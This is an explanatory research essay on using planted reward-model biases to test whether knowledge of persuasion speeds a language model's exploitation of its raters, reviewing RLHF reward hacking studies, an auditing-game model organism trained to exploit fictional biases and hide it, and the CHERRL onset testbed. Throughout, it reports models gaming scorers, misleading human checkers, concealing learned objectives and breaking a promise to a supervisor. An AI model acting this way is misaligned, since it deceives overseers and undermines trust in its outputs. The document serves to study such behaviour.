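# Planted reward-model biases as a test of whether persuasion knowledge speeds up the exploitation of raters

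## What a planted bias makes measurable

A planted-bias testbed is used to study how language models come to exploit the people or systems that score their answers. Researchers put a known error into the scorer, document it, train a model to score well, and count how many of the model's answers benefit from the error. This might settle whether a model would exploit its scorers later, or less completely, if its training text had contained nothing about how people are persuaded.

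### How a language model comes to depend on a rater

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It learns grammar and facts, along with whatever the text contains about people, including advice on selling, flattering and negotiating. Pretraining does not favour helpful answers over unhelpful ones, so developers add that preference afterwards, largely through feedback.

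Christiano, Leike and colleagues described an influential early version of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked non-experts to compare pairs of short clips of behaviour from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained the systems towards what people preferred. When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model then serves as the environment in which the main model, called the policy, trains (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In some newer setups, developers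 skip the reward model and directly use scores from an existing language model that has been given a grading rubric, called an LLM judge. "Rater" here covers people, reward models and LLM judges.

Rater exploitation means gaining reward through a rater's error rather than a better answer. Raters make mistakes, and training tends to reinforce behavior that benefits from those mistakes. A teacher short of time who gives longer essays better marks will soon receive longer essays. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while human evaluators watched through a camera. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the training algorithm reinforced the pose. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which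 made depth easier to judge.

### Why a rising score is hard to read

The robot was an easy case because anyone who moved the camera could see what had happened, but it is harder to tell with text. Suppose a policy's average score climbs from 6 to 8 out of 10 during training. The answers may have improved, or they may have shifted towards something the rater overvalues without getting any better.

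Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

We can observe an open-ended answer's total score, but not how much of it comes from true quality and how much from bias. The bias term combines many errors that act at once, so a change in the answers can rarely be traced to one cause. Nobody knows at which training step exploitation began either, so a method for detecting it can't be checked against the correct step.

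No one has a full list of what the bias term contains. Researchers have long known that RLHF can bias models towards length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports two further biases in reward models themselves. One depends on the position of material in an answer or a list of options, and the other is for or against text that resembles the style of particular language models. An experimenter who counted only errors from the previously known biases would have missed both.

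The ambiguity can be partly resolved for tasks that have an answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems with unit tests. They trained policies against ordinary proxies for human judgment, then paid people to check the answers, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. Training raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for passage answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. With the reward model built for the passage questions, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers to those questions, up from 41.0% before training.

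The study by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that RLHF can produce exploitation of real human raters without anyone intending it, but it is weaker evidence about timing and causes. They compared policies only before and after training, so they did not measure how the exploitation developed in between. They surveyed the raters afterwards to learn what had misled them, and the answers included fabricated evidence and subtle causal fallacies. This let them describe the errors, but they could not remove one to measure its effect.

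### A known error and a hidden reference

One way round the missing truth is to use a substitute for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which further gains in the proxy score, past some point, lower the quality that the proxy was supposed to predict.

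They found a formula for the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. Under reinforcement learning the gold score follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves further away. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). In their experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the policy could move further before the gold score began to fall.

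The second scorer is the most useful idea here because it lets an experimenter track the growing gap between the two scores. But the proxies' errors in that study arose on their own from limited size and data, and nobody had a list of them, so the gap measures total exploitation without showing how much each error contributed. Gao and colleagues also say the setup's main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A gold model that overvalues flattery would count flattery as quality.

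Planting an error supplies the breakdown. In the design that Wang and colleagues use, one LLM judge grades the answer against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen pattern, such as praise of the answer within the answer itself. The policy trains on

reward = reference score + w × (1 if the pattern is present, 0 if not)

where *w* sets the size of the bonus. The policy receives only the total, while the experimenters keep both parts. Take an invented case with w = 0.5 and a pattern that is absent at the start. If the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the reference score stays at 0.60, the whole gain came from the bonus, and the pattern must now be in 60% of answers (0.30 divided by 0.5). If the reference score had risen to 0.90 instead, none of the gain would be exploitation of the planted bias.

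The reference score excludes the planted bonus, but it still comes from an LLM judge with errors of its own that nobody has listed. A policy can exploit those errors at the same time as the planted bias, and the reference score then rises even if the responses haven't improved. Planting a bias therefore removes the ambiguity for only one error at a time, which may be enough for comparing two policies on that error.

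### The hypothesis and its rival

The test compares a policy with ordinary pretraining to one with persuasion-filtered pretraining, meaning pretraining on a corpus from which developers have removed text about persuading or manipulating people. Developers have already built filters for other subjects. The comparison requires persuasion-dependent biases, which are biases that a policy might exploit more easily if it knows how people are influenced. An example is a rater that rewards flattery or a false air of authority too highly. Such knowledge should not help a policy exploit a rater that rewards one arbitrary word too highly.

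In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that a model whose training text covered human persuadability starts with ready-made ways to win over a rater, such as giving a compliment before a weak argument, inventing an expert, or sounding more confident than the evidence warrants. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy produces. A policy that already makes these moves occasionally receives the bonus from the first steps, whereas a policy without them has to find each one by trial. If a training step samples 256 answers and the rewarded move appears in 1 answer in 50, each step contains about five examples to reinforce. At 1 in 5,000, an example appears about once every twenty steps, and one example may not be enough to shift the policy much.

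*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) offers the best analogy for a lasting disadvantage. The researchers taught copies of a small model to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. All three versions reached about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version with both methods reached at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any run. If persuasive moves behave like these methods, a filtered policy would exploit its rater more slowly and would also level off at a lower level of exploitation. Whether they do is quite uncertain, because the puzzle reward depended on a correct final answer, and a policy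 can discover compliments by chance much more easily than a method for inverting modular arithmetic.

The rival view is that reward alone will teach the same tricks. OpenAI's robot learned to exploit the camera angle by trial and error, without any text on the subject. A filter that removes text *about* persuasion also leaves in some sentences where somebody flatters or bluffs, and a policy needs only those examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support, reporting that the benefits of filtering discourse about AI out of pretraining data shrank after post-training. However, its experiments did not filter text about persuasion, and they measured misaligned behaviour in general rather than the exploitation of a rater. The human study by Wen and colleagues fits either view because it had no policy with filtered pretraining.

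Much of this disagreement may depend on how often the filtered policy produces the complete trick before training starts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sorts pairs of model and task by what the model can already do. If the model's samples already include complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If the model has all the component skills but rarely combines them, it has to learn to combine them, and if it lacks the skills themselves, they have to be supplied first. An unfiltered policy probably falls in the first group for most persuasive moves. A filtered policy can presumably still write a compliment and a confident sentence, so its most likely difficulty is combining them. In synthetic tasks with three small models, Qu found that a model could execute every component reliably and still fail to improve, because no complete solution ever appeared during training. A modest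 amount of supervised practice at combining the components was enough for learning to start. If the same applies here, the rival view holds only if the filtered policy at least occasionally samples the whole trick.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. Some policies that exploited a loophole more often before training nevertheless took longer to exploit it in half of their answers. The timing also changed with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same recipe. Loopholes in code differ from weaknesses in a reader, but the same caution applies to both. Comparing one filtered run with one unfiltered run would show very little, and a fair comparison needs an identical recipe and several repeats on each side.

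### How quickly and how fully

"Faster exploitation" can refer to onset, growth or ceiling, and the hypothesis makes a separate claim about each. Onset is the training step at which exploitation first passes a preset threshold. Growth is how steeply exploitation rises after that. The ceiling is the share of answers that exploit the bias once the rate has levelled off. The invented figures below give the percentage of answers that exploit a planted bias, for an unfiltered policy and for two possible outcomes for a filtered policy.

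| Training step | Unfiltered | Filtered: late, same ceiling | Filtered: late, lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | 88 | 25 | 22 |
| 400 | 90 | 68 | 38 |
| 500 | 90 | 88 | 45 |
| 600 | 90 | 90 | 45 |

With a threshold of 20%, onset comes at step 100 for the unfiltered policy and at step 300 in both filtered cases. The two filtered curves diverge only after that. Over the next hundred steps, the same-ceiling curve gains 43 points, about as many as the unfiltered policy gained after its own onset, while the lower-ceiling curve gains 16. The same-ceiling result would mostly favour the rival view, because the policy eventually learned the trick from reward and filtering only delayed onset by 200 steps. The lower-ceiling result would favour the strong form of the hypothesis, because more training no longer closes the gap.

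An experimenter who stopped at step 300 would see 25% and 22% and could not tell the two cases apart. Whether a run reaches onset also depends on the threshold. Deng and colleagues put onset at the step where half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw, which is sensible when the concern is exploitation taking over a run. By that standard, the lower-ceiling policy never reaches onset, although it exploits its rater in 45% of its answers. Some runs may also end before any exploitation appears, as happened in two of the eight combinations of task and bias that Wang and colleagues tried. Such a run establishes only that onset had not occurred by the last step.

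"How fully" also covers whether exploitation spreads to errors that training never rewarded, which a curve for a single bias cannot show. A policy that has earned its bonus through flattery might begin to invent experts too, even though that never earned a bonus. If background knowledge about persuasion links these tactics, exploitation should spread further in an unfiltered policy than in a filtered one that found flattery by accident, even if their flattery curves are identical. Measuring this requires a rater with many documented biases, such as the one built for the auditing game in the next section, so that experimenters can reward some of them and leave the rest unrewarded.

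## The auditing game's documented biases and their open replication

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built that model and how the replication team built a second one from openly available parts. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. According to the paper, the original researchers wrote synthetic documents describing 52 fictional reward-model biases, trained a model on the documents, and then trained it to exploit most of the biases while hiding that it did so.

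According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and Python variables written in camelCase, contrary to Python convention. They also give higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation or put a country's population in brackets after its name. They give lower scores to some features, such as advice to see a doctor in an answer about health. Most of these preferences are arbitrary and don't depend on persuasion.

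Exploitation is easy to count when a bias rewards odd behavior. Few models put chocolate in French onion soup without being trained to, so if a trained model does it often, the training is almost certainly responsible. Exploitation is harder to count when a bias penalizes content, because the model exploits it by leaving something out. An answer might omit the advice to see a doctor because training rewarded the omission, or because the answer is careless. For these biases, a raw exploitation rate means little without subtracting the rate measured before training.

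### How the replication trained its model

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and reused the original synthetic documents. In a stage called mid-training, they trained the model to predict the documents as plain text, mimicking pretraining, so its first exposure to the biases involved no reward.

After mid-training, Anthropic's researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and then reinforcement learning. The replication used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, because reinforcement learning at this scale needs infrastructure that few outside groups have. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

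To make the pairs, the researchers took prompts from UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations, and sampled six answers to each from the mid-trained model. For four of the six, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and wrote the first few lines of its response, in which it began to plan how to exploit the relevant biases. They then discarded the plan and kept the answer. They sampled the other two answers without the instruction or the opening lines.

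An LLM classifier then went through each answer with the list of biases and noted which were applicable, meaning that the answer offered a clear opportunity for them. Another classifier prompt picked out the biases that the answer actually applied. The score was

score = number of biases both applicable and applied

Suppose the prompt asks for an onion soup recipe and the score counts only two biases, chocolate and decimals. A recipe with "4.0 onions" and a square of dark chocolate scores 2, one with "4 onions" and the chocolate scores 1, and one with neither scores 0. The score doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so it corresponds to the bonus in the design that Wang, Hao and colleagues used, without a reference score.

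Because the score is a count, an answer can also raise it by introducing topics where more biases apply. If a soup recipe mentions France, for example, the population bias applies, and adding the country's population earns a point. A higher total could therefore come from exploiting each bias better or from covering more topics where biases apply. Testing each bias separately, on prompts where it clearly applies, avoids this problem.

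For each prompt, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring. In its standard form, DPO then minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( k [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, and *k* is a constant that controls how strongly the loss holds the policy to its starting point. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A property that both answers share, such as being in English, adds roughly the same amount to each logarithm and mostly cancels.

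A final stage trained the model not to reveal what it had learned about reward models when questioned. The training data are public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the account auditing-agents lists about 63,300 rows each for the supervised and preference datasets. Another group could therefore rerun the comparison between the two methods without generating new answers.

### Five biases the model read about but never practised

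The held-out biases are the most useful part of the replication for comparing policies. Of the 52 biases, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on 46 and kept 5 out of the preference data. The remaining one is probably the supposed penalty for admitting that RLHF has flaws, which the concealment stage covered. They removed every training example in which a held-out bias was applicable or applied. Then they wrote 100 test prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for five of the trained ones. At each stage of training, they sampled one answer per prompt and had an LLM judge decide whether it exploited the bias.

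DPO raised exploitation of the 46 trained biases and also of the five held-out ones. This suggests that the model learned something more general, close to "do what the documents say reward models like", since learning 46 separate habits should not have changed its behavior on the other five.

Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone gave a different result. It raised exploitation of the trained biases, but exploitation of the held-out ones fell below its level after mid-training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the classifier used to filter the data missed some cases where a held-out bias was applicable. The training data would then still contain answers that passed up a held-out bias, such as a recipe without chocolate when adding chocolate was one of those biases. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy everything about its examples, including the missing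 chocolate. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected recipes both lack chocolate, so its absence mostly cancels, and the model learns from the contrast between an answer that exploits several biases and one that exploits none.

This explanation fits the loss function, but it is a conjecture, and at least one other is possible. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small models that other researchers had given hidden decision rules by supervised fine-tuning. The originals scored 85.7% of their base model's level on a test of chat quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Versions retrained with DPO did significantly better on both. The original training used bare yes-or-no answers, which probably explains some of the damage. Still, supervised fine-tuning may have disturbed the replication's model more broadly and weakened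 its use of the documents. Relabelling a sample of the training data by hand would show how much the filter let through.

Either way, the training method can reverse the apparent result on held-out biases, which is another reason to train the filtered and unfiltered policies with the same recipe.

The sample size also limits what such a test can detect. With 100 answers, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100). The difference between two policies on one bias then has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap smaller than about 14 points could easily be chance. Pooling all five biases lowers that threshold to about 6 points, but the result then applies only to those five, and another five might generalise better or worse. More prompts would help detect smaller gaps, and more held-out biases would help show whether the result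 extends beyond these five.

"Held out" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers withheld the five biases from the preference stage, but the documents described all 52, so the model had read about the held-out biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The test therefore measures whether a policy trained to exploit some biases also exploits others it knows about. It does not show what happens with a bias that nobody has described.

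Another experiment in the replication came somewhat closer to testing new biases. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and asked about an unrelated article. The preference belonged to a reward model in some versions and to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician, in others. The Llama model followed the reward model's preference only slightly more than the others, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Anthropic's original model, built on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The replication therefore provides only weak evidence that its model tries to satisfy reward models' preferences beyond the ones it was trained on.

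Programming experiments offer some evidence of wider generalisation. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models by reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the tendency to exploit carried over to held-out tasks with a different structure. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, though a few kinds appeared only after fine-tuning. If the same holds for exploiting raters, a policy would generalise mostly to tricks it could already find, and a persuasion filter might then narrow the range of biases that exploitation spreads to.

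### The feature that activates on exploited biases

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model for a common mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The company Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama model, so the 52 biases had not shaped its features. Sheshadri and colleagues added up each feature's activity at a fixed position in the chat format across the preference prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

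One of these, feature 30277, activated on the words where the model applied a bias: populations in brackets, needless decimals, film recommendations, encouragement to vote. It also activated on the synthetic documents, both where they described the biases and where they mentioned the Oxford study they cite for them. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model had internally linked exploiting biases with what it had read about reward models.

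If that is right, a shared feature would support the behavioural evidence that the model had learned one general tendency. But the evidence is correlational, so the feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it. In the original model, feature 30277 responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, which could explain why it activates on decimals but hardly why it activates on film recommendations. A better test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model exploits several unrelated biases less.

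How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how visible it is inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small models with seven training techniques. They found that how easily a planted behaviour could be read depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the data were made. Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal post-training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end, often made it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of those models and found that training on synthetic documents could leave traces of the planted topic in a model's activity even on ordinary web text. Feature 30277 may partly be such a trace, left by training on many documents that discuss the same 52 biases together.

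### No curve, and no filtered policy

The replication gives an experimenter a documented list of biases, a procedure for scoring them and a test of generalisation. It can't show how quickly exploitation develops, because DPO trained the policy on answers collected beforehand, and most of the exploiting answers probably came from the prompts that told the model to exploit. The policy never had to find the chocolate trick by chance and repeat it because it was rewarded.

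Testing the model every hundred steps of DPO would show how fast the policy absorbs ready-made examples. The onset that matters here depends on how often the policy tries the trick unprompted. In the replication's procedure, the instructions would supply flattery even for a filtered policy that rarely flatters on its own, so the delay that the hypothesis predicts could disappear before measurement began.

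The experiment also had no filtered policy. It started from Llama 3.3, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining and post-training. A filtered version would need new pretraining, which is expensive at 70 billion parameters, so a comparison would probably have to use smaller models. Smaller models might give different results on held-out biases, since those results depend on a model acting on what it has read.

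### Telling the policy about a bias, or leaving it to find one

Mid-training poses a more basic problem for the comparison. If experimenters train a filtered model on documents explaining that raters give higher marks to answers that open with a compliment, the documents would restore part of what the filter removed. Even documents about a bias toward chocolate convey the general lesson that whoever scores an answer has predictable weaknesses and that catering to them raises the score.

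An older experiment shows how large the effect of such documents can be. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a comparison between two sets of copies of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. Both read descriptions of fictitious chatbots, but only one set read that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German. The experimenters then asked every copy, as Pangolin and in English, to write film reviews, and trained it by reinforcement learning on

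reward = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the answer is in German, 0 if not)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1. After 500 steps, the copies that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16, of which about 8.8 came from the German bonus. The control copies never discovered the bonus. They learned to write more positive reviews and levelled off at 0.94. These are averages over 50 runs for each condition, so luck in a single run can't explain the difference.

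Of the experiments discussed so far, this experiment comes closest to comparing a filtered policy with an unfiltered one. It has a known scoring error, online learning curves, and two groups that differ only in what they read beforehand. The descriptions covered how Pangolin behaves, so they probably made German answers slightly more likely at the start, and reinforcement learning then made them more frequent. The control copies were so unlikely to answer an English request in German that there were no such answers to reinforce, even with a bonus ten times larger than the ordinary reward.

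The result overstates the case for filtering. The missing documents described the exact trick, whereas a persuasion filter removes only general knowledge about people. Almost any chat model sometimes compliments users, so an unfiltered policy would presumably have a much smaller head start over a filtered one than in the Pangolin experiment.

Documents can also change a model's behaviour just by bringing up a subject. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, address this by training two copies of a model on documents that attribute opposite preferences to its grader, then measuring how much the copies' behaviour differs. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning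 run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both were well below the early version's rate before it was trained on any documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because all the documents discussed honesty and keeping promises at length.

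The replication's documents could have a similar side effect. A model trained on hundreds of pages about chocolate in recipes may add chocolate because the topic was so frequent in training, not because it expects a reward. Training a second copy on documents in which reward models penalize chocolate would separate the two explanations, since chocolate would appear equally often in both sets of documents and only the supposed preference would differ.

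A model that reads about an exploit won't necessarily use it, either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that documents taught models about reward hacking but, before reinforcement learning, barely increased how often they did it. An experimenter who uses documents to teach an exploit should therefore measure how often each policy uses it after reading them and before receiving any reward.

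Telling both policies about the biases makes exploitation more likely to appear within an affordable run, and the replication's held-out test can be used unchanged. But the comparison would then measure how well each policy carries out a tactic it has been told about. A filtered policy, told that its rater rewards false authority, might still invent an unconvincing expert. That would show a difference in skill, but it would be little evidence of how soon the policy would have found the tactic on its own.

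Leaving both policies to discover the biases fits the original question better, since nothing after pretraining restores what the filter removed. However, the runs would be longer, and some may end before exploitation begins. Results on held-out biases would also mean something different. If exploitation spreads from flattery to invented experts, no document about the rater can have suggested the link, so it must come from earlier training. Nothing about flattery suggests that a rater likes chocolate, so an undescribed, unrewarded chocolate bias would make a good control. Its rate should stay near zero in both policies.

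Running both versions would help show what the filter removed. Suppose filtering delays onset by 200 steps when neither policy has read about the bias, but causes no delay when both have. The filter would then have removed information that a few documents can restore, and any later text about what raters like could undo its benefit. If the delay persisted after both policies had read the documents, the filtered policy would be missing something harder to supply, probably practice in making a false claim sound true. The discovery version has to come first because there would be no delay to explain if both policies found the bias equally quickly on their own.

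## CHERRL: timing the exploitation of a bias injected into an LLM judge

Wang and colleagues turned their two-judge design into a testbed for the discovery version, in which the policy can learn about the planted bias only from the reward. They call it CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. The policy trains online, so the experimenters can record when exploitation begins.

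### The reward for one answer

Two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-27B supply the two parts of the reward. The clean judge gives a reference score from 0 to 1, and the biased judge adds a fixed bonus, α, if it finds the planted feature. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5 in the main experiments.

In an invented example, a user asks about a child's fever, and the judge is biased towards closing blessings. One answer gives sound advice and scores 0.70 from the clean judge. Its reward is also 0.70 because it contains no blessing. Another answer leaves out the warning signs that call for a doctor and scores 0.50, but it ends by wishing the child a speedy recovery. This raises its reward to 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00, which is 0.30 more than the better answer receives.

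CHERRL trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the group also contains two plain answers that score 0.60 each, the average is 0.725. The answer with the blessing is 0.275 above that average, while the best answer is 0.025 below it, so training makes the best answer slightly less likely. If none of the four answers had contained a blessing, the policy would have learned nothing about the bias from that prompt.

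### From two measurements to an onset

The reward gap at a training step is the average of reward minus clean score over all the answers sampled at that step. The subtraction leaves only the bonus:

reward gap = α × share of answers that earn the bonus

With α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the biased judge found the feature in 20% of answers.

Shortcut prevalence is the percentage of high-scoring answers, those with a reward of at least 0.99, that contain the feature. A step counts only if it has at least 20 high-scoring answers. A fixed text-matching rule decides whether the feature is present, so this measurement doesn't rely on the biased judge in the way the reward gap does. It overstates how common the feature is overall, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The feature can therefore be common among high-scoring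 answers while still fairly rare overall.

Wang and colleagues smooth both measurements over five steps. They combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and for each of the twelve pairs they find the first step that passes both. The onset is the most common of these steps, or the earlier one in a tie. The interval runs from the earliest of the twelve steps to the latest.

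Suppose that at step 200 the smoothed gap is 0.09 and prevalence is 22%. Those values pass two threshold pairs, 0.08 with 15% and 0.08 with 20%. If the measurements stay there until they jump to 0.13 and 35% at step 210, the other ten pairs pass at that step. The onset is then step 210, and the interval is 200 to 210.

As a check, five of the authors labelled 120 answers from before, around and after onset in four runs, without knowing which training step each came from. They agreed closely on how visible the feature was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can recognise the feature consistently, but it doesn't confirm the onset steps. An LLM agent that Wang and colleagues built to search training logs for exploitation provides better evidence for those steps. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the two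 judges' separate scores. The version running on Qwen3.5-plus put the onset inside the interval in four of six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two.

### Six onsets from eight settings

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with checkable constraints) and HealthBench (health conversations with grading rubrics). They tried four biases on each dataset. The lexical bias rewards particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewards blessings and similar warm closings, and the self-praise bias rewards statements that the answer meets the user's needs. The format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure.

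| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
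| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |

The odds ratio measures how closely the feature went with good answers early in training.

The tone bias had the earliest onset of all on HealthBench but no onset on VerInstruct, so onset depends on both the bias and the task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't exploit the bias in two settings because the feature is rare there. For example, a reply to a formatting instruction is unlikely to end with a blessing. They expect that the policy would have exploited both biases with longer training, but they didn't test this.

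Self-praise is the closest of the four biases to one that depends on persuasion, since it involves vouching for the answer to win over the judge. It was also the bias that took longest to exploit on both datasets. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably included plenty of text about persuasion, yet the model still needed more than 450 steps. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which such text gives a policy persuasion techniques that raise its reward from the first steps.

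For format on VerInstruct, the choice of thresholds alone can move the onset by 142 steps, so a 100-step delay between two policies' headline onsets would be hard to interpret. It would be safer to compare the policies separately at each of the twelve threshold pairs.

### What exploitation cost

Wang and colleagues compared the trained policies on benchmarks with policies trained with the clean judge alone. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7 and the policy trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 33.3. The lexical and format policies each fell to 27.3, and the self-praise policy fell to 23.7. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The lexical policy reached 44.4 and the tone policy 43.2, less than half the gain from training without a planted bias. The self-praise policy fell to 36.1.

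Self-praise did the most damage on both benchmarks, although its exploitation began last. Rewarding a policy for claiming success may reduce its incentive to succeed, whereas adding a closing "feel free" does not change the rest of the answer. This is only a guess, since there was only one policy per bias.

The results on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by another language model, are harder to interpret. The self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploiting policies' habits may have misled the evaluator, in which case a trick learned against one judge would work on another. But the self-praise policy from HealthBench scored lower than its counterpart, 8.5 against 10.6.

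### Biases that go with good answers

The first of Wang and colleagues' two findings is that a policy discovers a bias earlier when the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation had begun. Let B mean that an answer contains the feature, and T that it completes the task, which they define as a clean score above 0.5. Then

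odds ratio = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] ÷ [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

If 10% of good answers and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, and the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor answers, and a lower ratio means it is more common in poor ones.

Within each dataset, the lower the odds ratio, the later the onset. Wang and colleagues explain that when the ratio is low, the policy has to move away from answers that solve the task before it can find the bonus. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, and six unrelated pairs would give a correlation at least this negative about 3% of the time. Much of the pattern comes from the two self-praise runs, which had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Without them, the correlation across the four remaining runs is −0.4.

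The reward formula also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. If half of the answers without the feature are good, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the answers with it are good. Even if every good answer scored 1 and every poor one 0, answers with the feature would average only 0.15 lower on the clean score. The bonus adds 0.5, which leaves a net advantage of about 0.35. At an odds ratio of 1.09, the same calculation gives about 0.52. If a feature's speed of spread is proportional to its advantage, the onset at the lower ratio should come about 1.5 times as late, but on VerInstruct the self-praise onset came four times as late as the lexical one.

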